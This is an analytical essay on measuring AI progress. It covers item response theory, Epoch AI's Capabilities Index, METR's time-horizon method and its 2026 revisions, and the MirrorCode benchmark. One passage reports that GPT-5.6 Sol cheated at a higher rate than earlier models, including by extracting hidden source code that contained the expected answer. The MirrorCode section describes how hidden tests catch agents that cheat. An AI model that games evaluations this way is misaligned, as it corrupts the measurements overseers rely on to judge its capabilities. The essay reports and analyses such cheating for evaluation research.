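A student who gets 70% on a hard exam may be better than one who gets 90% on an easy exam. Item response theory deals with this by estimating every student's ability and every question's difficulty together. It infers that a question is hard if only strong students answer it correctly, and that a student is strong if they answer hard questions correctly. The two estimates depend on each other, but if enough students answer enough of the same questions, the results largely determine both.

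Questions also differ in discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of a right answer rises with ability. As a comment on *A benchmark is a sensor* explains, the theory shows how precisely a question measures people at each level of ability. In the usual version, the information from one answer is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the test-taker's chance of getting it right. That product is 0.25 when *p* is 50% and about 0.02 when *p* is 98%. Evaluators would therefore need about 13 of the easier questions to get as much information as one of the harder ones provides, which is why they learn so little about the best models from saturated benchmarks.

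### How the ECI works

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, treat a whole benchmark much as an exam designer treats one question:

$$\text{expected score} = \mathrm{logistic}\big(a\,(C - D)\big)$$

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch AI compares capability to a chess player's Elo rating.

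Suppose *a* is 1 and a new model raises the best capability from 2 to 4. On a benchmark of difficulty 0, the top score rises from 88% to 98%, a gain of 10 points. On a benchmark of difficulty 3, it rises from 27% to 73%, a gain of 46 points. Someone who saw only the first benchmark might conclude that progress had nearly stopped.

The index continues after a benchmark saturates because some models have been run on both the old test and its replacement. If a model known to have a capability of 2 scores 27% on a new benchmark with a slope of 1, the new benchmark's difficulty must be 3. A later model that scores 88% on it has a capability of 5, even if nobody ran that model on the old test, where it would have scored over 99%. Epoch AI's *Overview* says the index joins 41 benchmarks in this way. Epoch AI's *Methodology* says the real calculation fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes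 at once and uses Bayesian statistics to express the uncertainty.

The link between two benchmarks is only as reliable as the scores of the models tested on both. If one of these models scores 98% on a benchmark of difficulty 0, the formula gives it a capability of 3.9. At 99%, its capability would be 4.6. A single faulty question in a hundred could cause that one-point difference, yet it changes the capability estimate as much as a rise from 50% to 67%. Evaluators therefore need to run models on the new test before the old one saturates.

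The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses an arbitrary scale. The predicted benchmark scores stay the same if you add 10 to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve the slopes. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and there is no maximum. Because the scale is arbitrary, GPT-5's 15% higher score doesn't mean it is 15% more capable. A model built for one specialty can also get a low ECI despite being excellent at it.

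In its *FAQ*, Epoch AI acknowledges that a single ECI value means nothing alone, and compares the index to an IQ test. It also says that the scale is linear, so a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it. This is hard to defend, because the size of a gain depends on the assumed curve. Scores of 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% are one unit apart on the logistic curve. On the Cauchy curve, which is also S-shaped but flattens out much more slowly at both ends, the same steps are 0.9, 1.7 and roughly 4 units. Data from many benchmarks could favour one curve over the other, but only if all the benchmarks share the same shape, and there is no obvious reason why a set of science questions and a set of programming jobs should. The ECI is therefore better at ranking models than at measuring how far apart they are.

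### Does human time predict difficulty for models?

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, which avoids an arbitrary unit. This scale is sound only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models, and each doubling of human time adds about the same amount of difficulty.

Nguyen and Fithian tested both conditions in October 2026, using METR's public results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They estimated each task's difficulty mainly from which models solved it, then fitted a flexible curve between difficulty and the logarithm of human time rather than assuming a straight line. Human time predicts difficulty well over the whole range, but the curve is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so human time barely predicts difficulty there. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours,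 although both are tenfold increases. The curve may be flat for short tasks because people spend much of their time reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer, which makes the task longer but no harder for a model.

To check that the flexible curve wasn't fitting noise, they predicted results on groups of related tasks left out of the fit. Their two statistical models were more accurate than a version of METR's method on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from AI models of the GPT-4 era, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of the new horizons for these models fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest AI models, the three methods give nearly the same curves. The flat stretch therefore mostly changes the account of 2023 and 2024, when frontier models were passing through it.

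The horizons METR publishes hardly depend on the conversion to time. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it to minutes. After they rescaled these abilities to fit METR's axis, the points were almost identical to METR's horizons (R² = 0.996), and closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons were. METR's straight line can't fit the flat stretch, and each model's result depends on the whole suite, so the published figure behaves like an overall ability score labelled in minutes. This supports using the graph to compare models, but not to judge whether a model can do ten-minute jobs. Tasks longer than those in the suite also may not follow the same line.

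Evidence from other kinds of work is mixed. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 computer-use tasks, and two annotators estimated how long each would take a person. GPT-5.5 fully completed 24% of the tasks under 45 minutes, 19% of those from 45 to 90 minutes, 17% from 90 to 137 minutes, 5% from 137 to 163 minutes, and none of the longer ones. The groups are small, so the differences among the first three could easily be due to chance. The drop after 137 minutes is clearer, since GPT-5.5 completed about 14 of the 70 tasks below that length and only 1 of the 38 above it.

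*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* applied METR's method to a set of mathematical programming puzzles. The 2026 study compared that method with a rival formula in which success decays exponentially as human time increases. Both ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave similar horizons, but the study treats the horizons as summaries of results on that benchmark, not as fixed properties of a model. According to Nguyen and Fithian, Mertens and colleagues found that human time predicted AI success poorly across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. METR had reached a similar conclusion about questions on videos. Human time is therefore a reasonable measure of difficulty for software and some related work, but anyone applying it elsewhere has to check it again.

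### How much the horizons depend on the analysis

Even within software, a model's estimated horizon depends on how the analyst fits the curve. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, and the correction lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. Alexander Barry then wrote a note for METR that looked for other choices that might affect the estimates.

In one of Barry's tests, improving a model's results lowered its horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. When Barry edited its results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, including the few it had failed, that horizon fell to 9 hours. The logistic curve puts a strong model's success rate on very short tasks close to 100%, so a few careless failures there flatten the whole curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at longer tasks. Removing the failures made the curve steeper, which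 lowered the 50% horizon but nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to more than two hours.

Barry tried about ten other ways to fit the curve. For recent models, the reasonable ones lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The version that best predicted results on unseen groups of tasks used the same slope for every model. Giving each model its own slope, as METR does, apparently adds more noise than information.

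Errors in the human times probably also make the horizons of the best models too long. Barry estimates that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the lengths METR's researchers estimated without a timing fall within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are therefore likely to include many whose lengths are too high by chance. Barry added extra noise to the data, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The results suggested that frontier models' horizons should be about 30% shorter, although he couldn't rule out any reduction from 0 to 60%.

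*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, published by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) on 29 November 2026, tests only the human times. It accounts for failed attempts, tasks that only a few people tried, and tasks with no successful attempt. Including the resulting uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals for the horizons by 14%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

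| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Use another reasonable success curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models | METR |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | Usually within 5–10%, but 40% lower for Opus 4.6 | METR |
| Treat no task as longer than 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models | METR |
| Correct for random errors in task lengths | About 30% lower for frontier models, very uncertain | METR |
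| Count failed human attempts | 28–47% higher | ErnestScribbler |
| Make all human times too long or too short by the typical difference between people | Up to 2.3 times higher or lower | ErnestScribbler |

Barry doubts that contamination explains why Opus 4.6's horizon drops when the public tasks are removed, though the drop looks like a sign of it. Most of the drop comes from four RE-Bench optimisation tasks on which the model did far better than Opus 4.5, and a few tasks can move a horizon by hours. The model is also good at this kind of optimisation generally, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks.

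A model's second attempt at a task provides much less information than its first attempt at a different one. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that a model would pass all its runs or fail all of them on about 60% of tasks if every run were an independent trial with the success rate that the curve predicts. The actual figure is 83%. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) found that runs from the same batch were not clearly more alike than runs from different batches, although the uncertainty is large for frontier models.

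The 80% horizon is less reliable than the 50% one, because analysts disagree even about whether METR's estimates are too high or too low. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, also used item response theory and concluded that METR overstates 80% horizons about tenfold, whereas most of Barry's alternatives raise them. He also found that four differently shaped trends fit the past data equally well. Still, nobody in this debate disputes that horizons have grown very quickly. According to a reply to *How to game the METR plot*, many different success curves produce exponential growth.

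### Times from people who succeeded

METR times only the people who finish a task successfully, which seems like a flaw. If three people give up after six hours and one finishes in four, METR records four hours. The usual remedy is survival analysis, a set of methods from medical statistics that would count each of the three failures as evidence that the task takes longer than six hours.

Thomas Kwa of METR agrees that including failed attempts would make the estimated task lengths longer, but he defends leaving them out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty, such as METR's bonus scheme. His defence is fair, since treating every early exit as a sign of difficulty would introduce a different error. Horizons should probably be somewhat higher, by at most 47% on ErnestScribbler's estimate.

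Other conventions have effects of similar size. An ordinary average of the times for successful attempts would be about 25% higher than METR's geometric mean. The contractors were skilled professionals, but Kwa says top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster, which would shorten the horizons. He argues that consistency matters more than the choice of convention, because a constant error does not change the doubling time.

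Errors in the human times would distort the doubling time only if they changed with task length. Suppose the recorded times are right for one-minute tasks but half as long as they should be for 16-hour tasks, perhaps because only the best people finish those. The range would then cover 11 doublings instead of 10, and a doubling time of seven months would become about 6.4 months. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this bias without more data on who attempted which tasks, and has asked METR for that data. The bias would have to be very large to overturn the long-run trend, but it could matter more over short periods. Kwa relays a colleague's warning that most of the longer tasks lack human timings, so a systematic error in their estimated lengths could distort the apparent speed-up in progress in 2025.

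### Minutes as a unit of capability

None of these corrections resolves the objection that capability may have no natural unit. Whether progress is exponential depends on what the vertical axis of METR's graph measures. The graph is famous for its exponential curve, and *Against the METR graph* (Witkin, 2026) describes how people share it to imply that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

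It is more natural to treat each doubling of the horizon as an equal step in capability than to treat capability as proportional to the horizon. Exponential growth in the horizon then means steady growth in capability. METR estimated a horizon of just under five hours for Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the horizon, Opus 4.6 would be more than twice as capable as Opus 4.5, and the step between these two successive versions would be larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. Almost nobody would describe the two models that way.

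Human working times also favour the second reading. METR's maintainers fixed issues in their own code 5 to 18 times as fast as outside contractors because they knew the code. If a moderate advantage in knowledge can make a task ten times as fast to complete, then a tenfold longer horizon may also reflect a moderate gain. The example also shows that a task's length depends on who does it.

But employers pay for workers' time, so minutes are the right unit for some purposes. An agent that can replace a day of work may be worth several times as much as one that can replace an hour, even if it is only modestly more capable. The choice of axis depends on the question and can't be made from METR's data.

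METR's answers are mostly about the shape of the trend. It reports that an exponential fits the horizons of models up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would rise to infinity at a definite date. This shows how the horizon grew in minutes, but not whether human time is a sound unit for measuring capability. Kwa makes only a modest claim for the unit, describing the horizon as a way to turn benchmark results and human timings into an intuitive comparison with people. The unit is defensible for that purpose, though most people who share the graph claim more.

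### Familiar tasks and new ones

Another objection is that difficulty has many sources and time captures only some of them. *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, a 2025 essay, notes that Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen about three to sail the Northwest Passage. It would be odd to conclude that Amundsen's achievement was three-fifths as hard. The essay also finds no sensible way to use a time horizon to describe how Isaac Newton differed from other people.

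METR can accept much of this, since it never claimed to rank all human achievements. The essay's stronger argument is about how evaluators select tasks. An automatic test needs a precise criterion of success, so someone must already know what a solution looks like. Many important problems are hard because nobody knows that yet. Tasks with known criteria also tend to be the ones AI companies can train on. The tests would then overstate what models can do on other problems, and progress on tasks with known criteria would be little help in predicting when models will solve the rest.

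Kwa concedes much of the point about training, since any task a program can grade can also be used to train models. He says it would be hard for METR to write gradable tasks that don't overstate real-world performance at all, because they would have to be more realistic than the exercises AI companies build. He also accepts that the selection could be biased, because METR mostly writes tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within one or two years.

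In the comments on the essay, defenders of METR's measure compared it to scaling laws, which relate a model's size and training data to how well it predicts text. Those laws made good predictions even though nobody derived them from a theory of intelligence either. Another reply was that a measure of AI needn't describe differences between people. Aliens with enormous working memories might differ from one another in ways unrelated to memory, even though memory limits human thinking. The essay's author answered that scaling laws have more evidence behind them, and that METR's checks on messier tasks and real software issues are narrow compared with the question of when AI will transform the world.

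Both sides have a point, because they are defending different predictions. Evidence that horizons grew at similar rates on messier tasks and in several other fields supports extending the trend to other tasks that evaluators can specify and check. It gives much weaker support for predicting when models will make discoveries whose form nobody can describe in advance. Nguyen and Fithian's statistics can't strengthen that support, because they depend on the assumptions that the tasks are representative and that human time means the same thing for all of them.

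### Do the two scales confirm each other?

The ECI and METR's time horizons broadly agree on which models are better, and both show progress speeding up in 2024. If the two measures were independent, their agreement would be strong evidence that the speedup was real.

METR's time horizons and the ECI are less independent than they look, because METR's formula is the ECI's with the logarithm of human time in place of a benchmark's estimated difficulty. In both, a model's position depends mostly on how many items it passes and how hard they are. Nguyen and Fithian's finding that METR's horizons almost match abilities on an abstract scale shows how similar the two measures are. Since METR converts its scale from logarithms back into time, we would expect a single underlying pattern to produce both a steady rise on the ECI's scale and an exponential rise in minutes.

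The speed-up could also come from a flaw that both scales share. With the logistic formula, a change in the tests can look like a change in the models if later tests are more sensitive to the same improvement, as longer jobs may be. If a model's success rate on a single step rises from 95% to 98%, its score on a single-step test rises by three percentage points, but its success rate on a job of 20 such steps, all of which must succeed, rises from 36% to 67%. METR's scale combines single-step tasks of a few seconds with multi-step jobs. The ECI has added many newer benchmarks that test mathematics, programming and long chains of reasoning, where models trained to reason are strongest. Steady progress could therefore look like acceleration on both scales as models moved from the older kind of test to the newer.

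The ECI has some protection against this because it estimates a separate slope for each benchmark. But it can only distinguish a sharper test from a faster-improving model by assuming that every benchmark has the same curve shape. METR's method has less protection because it fits a slope to each model rather than to each task.

The timing doesn't fit this explanation well, at least for METR. Most models from GPT-3.5 on already passed nearly all the single-step tasks, and GPT-4 had a horizon of several minutes in 2023. Epoch AI dates the faster growth in METR's measure to October 2024, well after frontier models had moved from one kind of task to the other. There is also an obvious alternative explanation, that the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024 caused a real speedup. METR keeps most of its tasks private, so leaked answers are unlikely to have produced the same change on both scales.

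The two scales agree on which models are better, which is good support for both because they use largely different tasks and only one uses human timings. Their agreement about the speed-up deserves less weight, perhaps closer to one and a half pieces of evidence than two. A cleaner test would run models from before and after 2024 on one set of tasks that distinguishes between models equally well at every level of difficulty. That set would need many more hard tasks than METR had when the best models it tested reached the limit of its suite.

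## 2026: METR's long-task suite is outgrown and extended

METR spent 2026 trying to keep its tasks hard enough to test the newest models. It enlarged the suite in January, found it nearly saturated by March, and in May began warning readers not to rely on any time-horizon estimate above 16 hours. It extended the suite again in November.

### January: new tasks and a steeper trend

METR released Time Horizon 1.1 on 29 January 2026. The update added 73 HCAST tasks that had passed METR's quality checks since the original study, removed 15 tasks and revised 53. The total rose from 170 tasks to 228, of which 102 were unchanged. The removed and revised tasks mostly had confusing descriptions, scoring errors, or loopholes that let an agent earn points without doing the work.

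The new suite has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. Only five of these have measured human times, one fewer than in the old suite, and METR estimated the lengths of the other 26. The extra tasks still made the measurements more precise. The upper end of the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its estimated time horizon in the old suite to 2.3 times in the new one.

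The new tasks also made progress look faster. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time of horizons fell from 165 to 131 days, raising yearly growth from about 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. METR's estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and says it had no strict rule for choosing them. It also re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, so the two trends cover slightly different sets of models.

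METR also switched its testing software at the same time, from its own Vivaria to UK AISI's Inspect, but this explains little of the shift. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria on the old tasks, but the choice hardly mattered on the new suite, where o3's horizon, for example, was 116 minutes with Vivaria and 119 with Inspect. METR had also run the first version of GPT-4 on the new tasks with Vivaria before OpenAI withdrew the model, so the change of software can't be why that model's estimate fell.

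The new doubling time of 131 days is just inside the old estimate's 95% interval of 129 to 211 days. METR points out that this is weak reassurance, because the interval shows how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and most of these tasks were in both suites. Changing some of the tasks moved the doubling time by 21%, whereas it moved by less than 10% when ErnestScribbler varied the human times. The long-run doubling time stayed at about seven months, partly because METR kept its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Over two or three years, though, the choice of tasks greatly affects how fast AI seems to be improving.

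Many readers saw the faster trend as the main news. *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on tasks with a score) took up a sizeable share of companies' spending on computing.

### February to May: the interval widens

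On 20 February METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its graph with a horizon of about 14.5 hours (95% interval 6 to 98 hours). After METR corrected its fitting mistake in March, the estimate fell to about 12 hours (5.3 to 66). The corrected estimate was still twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier.

The first figure caused alarm. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that the mood among people who follow the graph had gone from feverish to panicked. *The scariest chart in AI*, from the newsletter Natural 20, described the result as nearly two days of expert labour replaced in a single session, which ignores that the model is expected to fail half the tasks of that length. METR's staff were more cautious. Lee quotes David Rein's reminder on Twitter: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we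 really mean it."

METR's estimates had become much noisier in a single step. The table gives its January estimates for four models and its March estimate for Opus 4.6.

| Model | 50% horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) | Upper end divided by lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.0 | 0.5–1.8 | 3.3 |
| o3 | 2.0 | 1.2–3.4 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 | 2.0–8.0 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 | 2.8–12.2 | 4.3 |
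| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 5.3–66 | 12.5 |

When a test scored in hours saturates, the upper limit of its estimates becomes uncertain. On MMLU, the best models end up with nearly the same percentage, and the uncertainty about their abilities looks small because no score can pass 100%. METR converts success rates into hours, which have no maximum, so only tasks that a model mostly fails can put an upper limit on its time horizon. Because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, its results gave a fairly good lower limit and a very poor upper one.

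Suppose the suite has five tasks that take people 24 hours each, and the success curve has the typical slope of 0.6. A model with a 12-hour horizon should pass 35% of them, or 1.8 of the five. A model with a 48-hour horizon should pass 65%, or 3.2. A fourfold difference in horizon therefore changes the expected score by only one or two tasks. Shorter tasks can't reliably distinguish the models either, since the two would pass 90% and 97% of one-hour tasks, and a few careless mistakes could hide that gap.

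By the same arithmetic, a single task can change the estimate considerably. If a model passes three of the five instead of two, its success rate at that length rises from 40% to 60%, and a horizon estimated from those tasks alone would be about 2.5 times as long. The rest of the suite reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task might have changed the 14.5-hour figure for Opus 4.6 to something like 8 or 20 hours.

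In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes that she doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and their human times are more often guesses than those of shorter tasks. Only weeks after the enlarged suite's release, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called it "nearly saturated".

The interval for Opus 4.6 covers 3.6 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at 131 days per doubling. Opus 4.6 could therefore be well ahead of the trend or barely better than Opus 4.5. Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real. That was a fair conclusion from the Opus 4.6 result alone, but the evidence for the speed-up that began in late 2024 comes from many more models.

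In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, to its graph with a time horizon of at least 16 hours. Only five tasks in the suite were that long, and METR posted its warning about horizons above 16 hours the same day. It had not yet published horizons for several other recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and it advises readers not to treat the graph as a complete record of the most capable models.

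### What longer tasks would cost

The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, and Lee suggests lengths of 40, 80 and 160 hours. In one of the suite's hardest existing tasks, the agent has to repair the control program of a four-wheeled robot so that the robot follows curved paths quickly even when its wheels slip. For each task like this, METR has to design the problem, write a program that scores the result, and pay people to complete the task.

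*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of the last step, timing human specialists, for 50 new tasks of 32 hours each. Two attempts at each task would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. At METR's minimum rate, which Lee gives as $50 an hour, the same hours would cost $160,000, so the larger figure assumes specialists who charge over $300 an hour. If half the attempts fail, as often happened on METR's longer tasks, getting two successes per task would take about 6,400 hours and raise either total.

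A million dollars is very little compared with what AI companies spend on computing. Finding the people may be harder than finding the money. The 3,200 hours amount to 80 full working weeks, and Lee expects METR to struggle to recruit experienced programmers for tasks that each take several weeks, because many would have to leave their jobs.

It is possible to estimate roughly what the money would buy. If *n* tasks have the same length as a model's horizon, the model has a 50% chance on each, and the standard error of the horizon, measured in doublings, is

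$$SE = \frac{1}{b\sqrt{n \times 0.5 \times 0.5}}$$

where *b* is the slope of the success curve. With 50 tasks and a slope of 0.6, the standard error is 0.47 doublings. A model with a 32-hour horizon would then have a 95% interval from about 17 to 61 hours. This is as precise as METR's estimates for the models of 2025, although the calculation is somewhat optimistic because it treats the slope and the human times as known.

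The measurements would lose this precision after three more doublings of the time horizon, which take 13 months at the pace of Time Horizon 1.1. The best model would then pass 86% of the 32-hour tasks, and METR would again have too few tasks that it fails. Lee thought that tasks of up to 160 hours would extend the suite's useful life by at least a couple of years, assuming the time horizon doubled every six or seven months. By the end of 2026, it seemed to be doubling almost twice as fast. METR also worked with Epoch AI on MirrorCode, a set of long programming tasks, but models could already do part of it during development.

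Lee also doubts that money can solve the whole problem. Few jobs that last weeks are as tidy as METR's tasks, and employers struggle to judge even human workers on such jobs, so it isn't clear what an evaluator should count as success for an agent.

### June to September: evaluations without a horizon

METR kept testing new models before their release, but it relied less on time horizons. For its June 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos 5, METR ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find an upper limit quickly. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve, and METR found no limit. METR said it would need more hard tasks that were ready to use.

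METR noticed weaknesses that the software scores didn't capture. Mythos 5 occasionally misread subtle instructions in difficult tasks. On a separate, more open-ended research problem, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. Based partly on these weaknesses and partly on background information, METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. No time horizon measured on the 1.1 suite could have supported that judgement.

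Cheating caused a different problem later that month. METR normally runs a model six times on each task to estimate its horizon. Software and staff flag suspicious runs, and several reviewers decide whether to change the scores. METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol reports a higher detected cheating rate than for any public model METR had tested with the same basic scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended heavily on which cheating runs METR caught and how METR scored them. Because the suite had so few long tasks, changing a handful of scores could move the estimate by hours.

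METR's September 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR added a few tests of its own. In Sunlight, the agent does open-ended research and writes a report. Another test is a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. A third, LMCA, tests reasoning about conceptual arguments. METR's evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 the same month also used the training contest and LMCA, as two of its five tasks. Such results can show whether a model is useful for AI research, but they can't extend the graph because they have no common scale in hours.

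### November: a work week, mostly by estimate

METR published its second extension on 20 November in the update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which examines how much public models could speed up AI research and development. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added more open-ended tasks, as well as tasks it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite.

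Horizons had kept growing on tasks that a program can score. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites the technology publication The Information in reporting that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. Faisal also cites it for the finding that the length of task frontier models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months.

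A doubling time of 3.6 months means tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown that some readers had expected in January had not yet appeared. The figure also doesn't show that progress sped up during 2026. It falls between the two estimates from Time Horizon 1.1, which were 4.3 months for models since 2023 and 2.9 months for models since 2024, and changing the tasks in January had by itself shortened the doubling time by a fifth. Press reports compared the new figure with a doubling time of four months, which they attributed to METR's original graph. METR's original estimate was seven months, and four months is closer to the 4.3 months from Time Horizon 1.1.

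The human times in the new suite are mostly estimates, according to Faisal, and METR had not paid for thousands of hours of timed attempts. Times on the original scale were usually recorded, while those at the top of the new scale are usually someone's estimate of how long the job would take. The people making these estimates may share a tendency to guess too high or too low.

Such a bias could greatly distort estimates of progress over short periods. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February, and by September GPT-6 Astra was available with a horizon of about 40 hours. These figures imply 1.7 doublings in seven months, or one every four months. If the time estimates for the longest tasks were double the true values, GPT-6 Astra's horizon would be nearer 20 hours, and the doubling time would be more than nine months. The 12-hour figure is also very uncertain, so comparing these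 two models is a poor way to measure the pace of progress. However, it would take much larger errors to account for the growth from one hour in early 2025.

Nguyen and Fithian had recommended in October that evaluators publish diagnostic plots alongside time horizons, especially when they extend a suite to longer tasks. The November update has an appendix on such diagnostics and another on how METR estimated difficulty. The diagnostics can help readers spot tasks that are much easier or harder for models than expected from their length, but they can't confirm how long a task takes a human if nobody measured it.

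### Designing evaluations and judging arguments

The update also includes judgement tasks, which experts have to assess because nobody can check the results quickly or automatically. METR chose some that matter for automating AI research. A model that can write any program might still be of limited use to a laboratory if it can't tell which experiments are worth running.

One reason to expect models to be weaker here is that reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is vague or takes months to show, as in choosing a research direction. It has produced large gains in programming and mathematics, where a program can check each answer immediately and reward the model for correct ones.

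In one judgement task, models had to design new AI evaluations that METR could use in its own research. METR's researchers scored the proposals and found none of them useful. But Newsroom America also reports that METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The two findings are consistent only if the bar is lower than the standard METR applies to evaluations it would run. A proposal might be competent without being better than what METR's staff already had in mind.

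The task is realistic because designing evaluations is METR's own job and its staff know what they need, but it also depends on the needs and taste of one organisation. A result of zero useful proposals doesn't show whether the models missed by a little or a lot, much as a perfect score on an easy test doesn't show how far a model's ability exceeds the test. The ratings against the bar are more informative, but two verdicts a year apart are too few to extrapolate from.

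In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR's September evaluations had used similar material in LMCA. Judging an argument doesn't require a long sequence of actions, which METR had earlier thought was the main difficulty for agents, so if models do badly at this task, length can't be their only limitation. But people disagree about philosophical arguments, so a model's score depends partly on whose ratings the evaluators take as correct.

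The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the move to more creative evaluations and said he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended work. He thinks a fuller understanding will take much more research. The author and investor Ramez Naam was more critical of the graph. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) argues that any test a program can mark as passed or failed favours clear-cut tasks over messy real work, even within computer science. Naam believes forecasts based on such tests greatly exaggerate what AI can do inside companies, but he credits METR with recognising the problem and trying to fix it.

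METR doesn't expect to fix this quickly. It has few judgement tasks, and each result takes experts' time, so it can't collect as many results as the original trend line required. Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

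## 2026: tests without a fixed ceiling or an answer key

In May 2026 Greg Burnham advised in Epoch AI's newsletter that a new reasoning test should drop at least one of four usual properties: its tasks are text-only, short, easy to grade, and done better by humans than by models. Dropping only the text-only property hasn't kept tests difficult for long so far, since models with a suitable scaffold saturated the games of ARC-AGI-3 in six months. The more ambitious tests of 2026 drop at least one of the other three.

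### Long tasks with an exact specification

Epoch AI and METR built MirrorCode to find out how large a program an agent can write on its own. The agent has to rebuild an existing command-line program (one that people operate by typing commands) without seeing its source code. Epoch AI runs each task as follows:

1. The agent receives the program's documentation, some example test inputs, and a copy of the program that it can run but not read. It has no internet access.
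2. It tries any inputs it likes on the original, observes the outputs, and writes its own version.
3. It can score its draft on the visible tests as often as it wants.
4. After it submits, the evaluators move its code to a separate environment that doesn't contain the original. They run it on all the tests, including about a third that the agent has never seen.
5. The output must match the original's exactly on every test. Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests.

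The hidden tests catch an agent that stores the answers in a table, and the separate environment catches one that calls the original program. Epoch AI also told agents to cheat, and none succeeded.

MirrorCode has 25 target programs. Before its release, Tom Adamczewski said on the Epoch AI podcast that they ranged from simple utilities to programs of about 100,000 lines, such as the interpreter for Apple's configuration language Pkl. The same set-up could in principle extend to the largest software projects, which have tens of millions of lines.

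Claude Opus 4.7 led at the release with 56%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, but every model failed on the most complex programs. Import AI (2026) quotes the developers' estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. In the best-known result, Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. It estimates that a programmer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best version passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, so strictly speaking the agent failed. The estimate of human time spans three doublings, or about a year of progress at recent rates, which is too wide to extend METR's graph with any precision.

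Adamczewski thinks the exact specification explains much of this success. The agent can always check what the program should do and how much of it already works, so it can condense its earlier notes and keep going long after its working memory has filled. Few software jobs come with a finished copy of the result. MirrorCode is therefore good evidence about precisely specified programming but much weaker evidence about jobs where someone must first decide what the software should do.

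The benchmark is easy to repeat but expensive. Epoch AI's leaderboard uses the 15 larger programs, each in two programming languages, with three attempts per task. If each of the 90 attempts cost as much as the gotree run, testing one model would cost about $23,000. A single attempt at one of the largest programs cost $2,600 and took 19 days, which would have exceeded the leaderboard's seven-day limit. The leaderboard's budgets also differ from the original study's, so its scores are not directly comparable with the results at launch.

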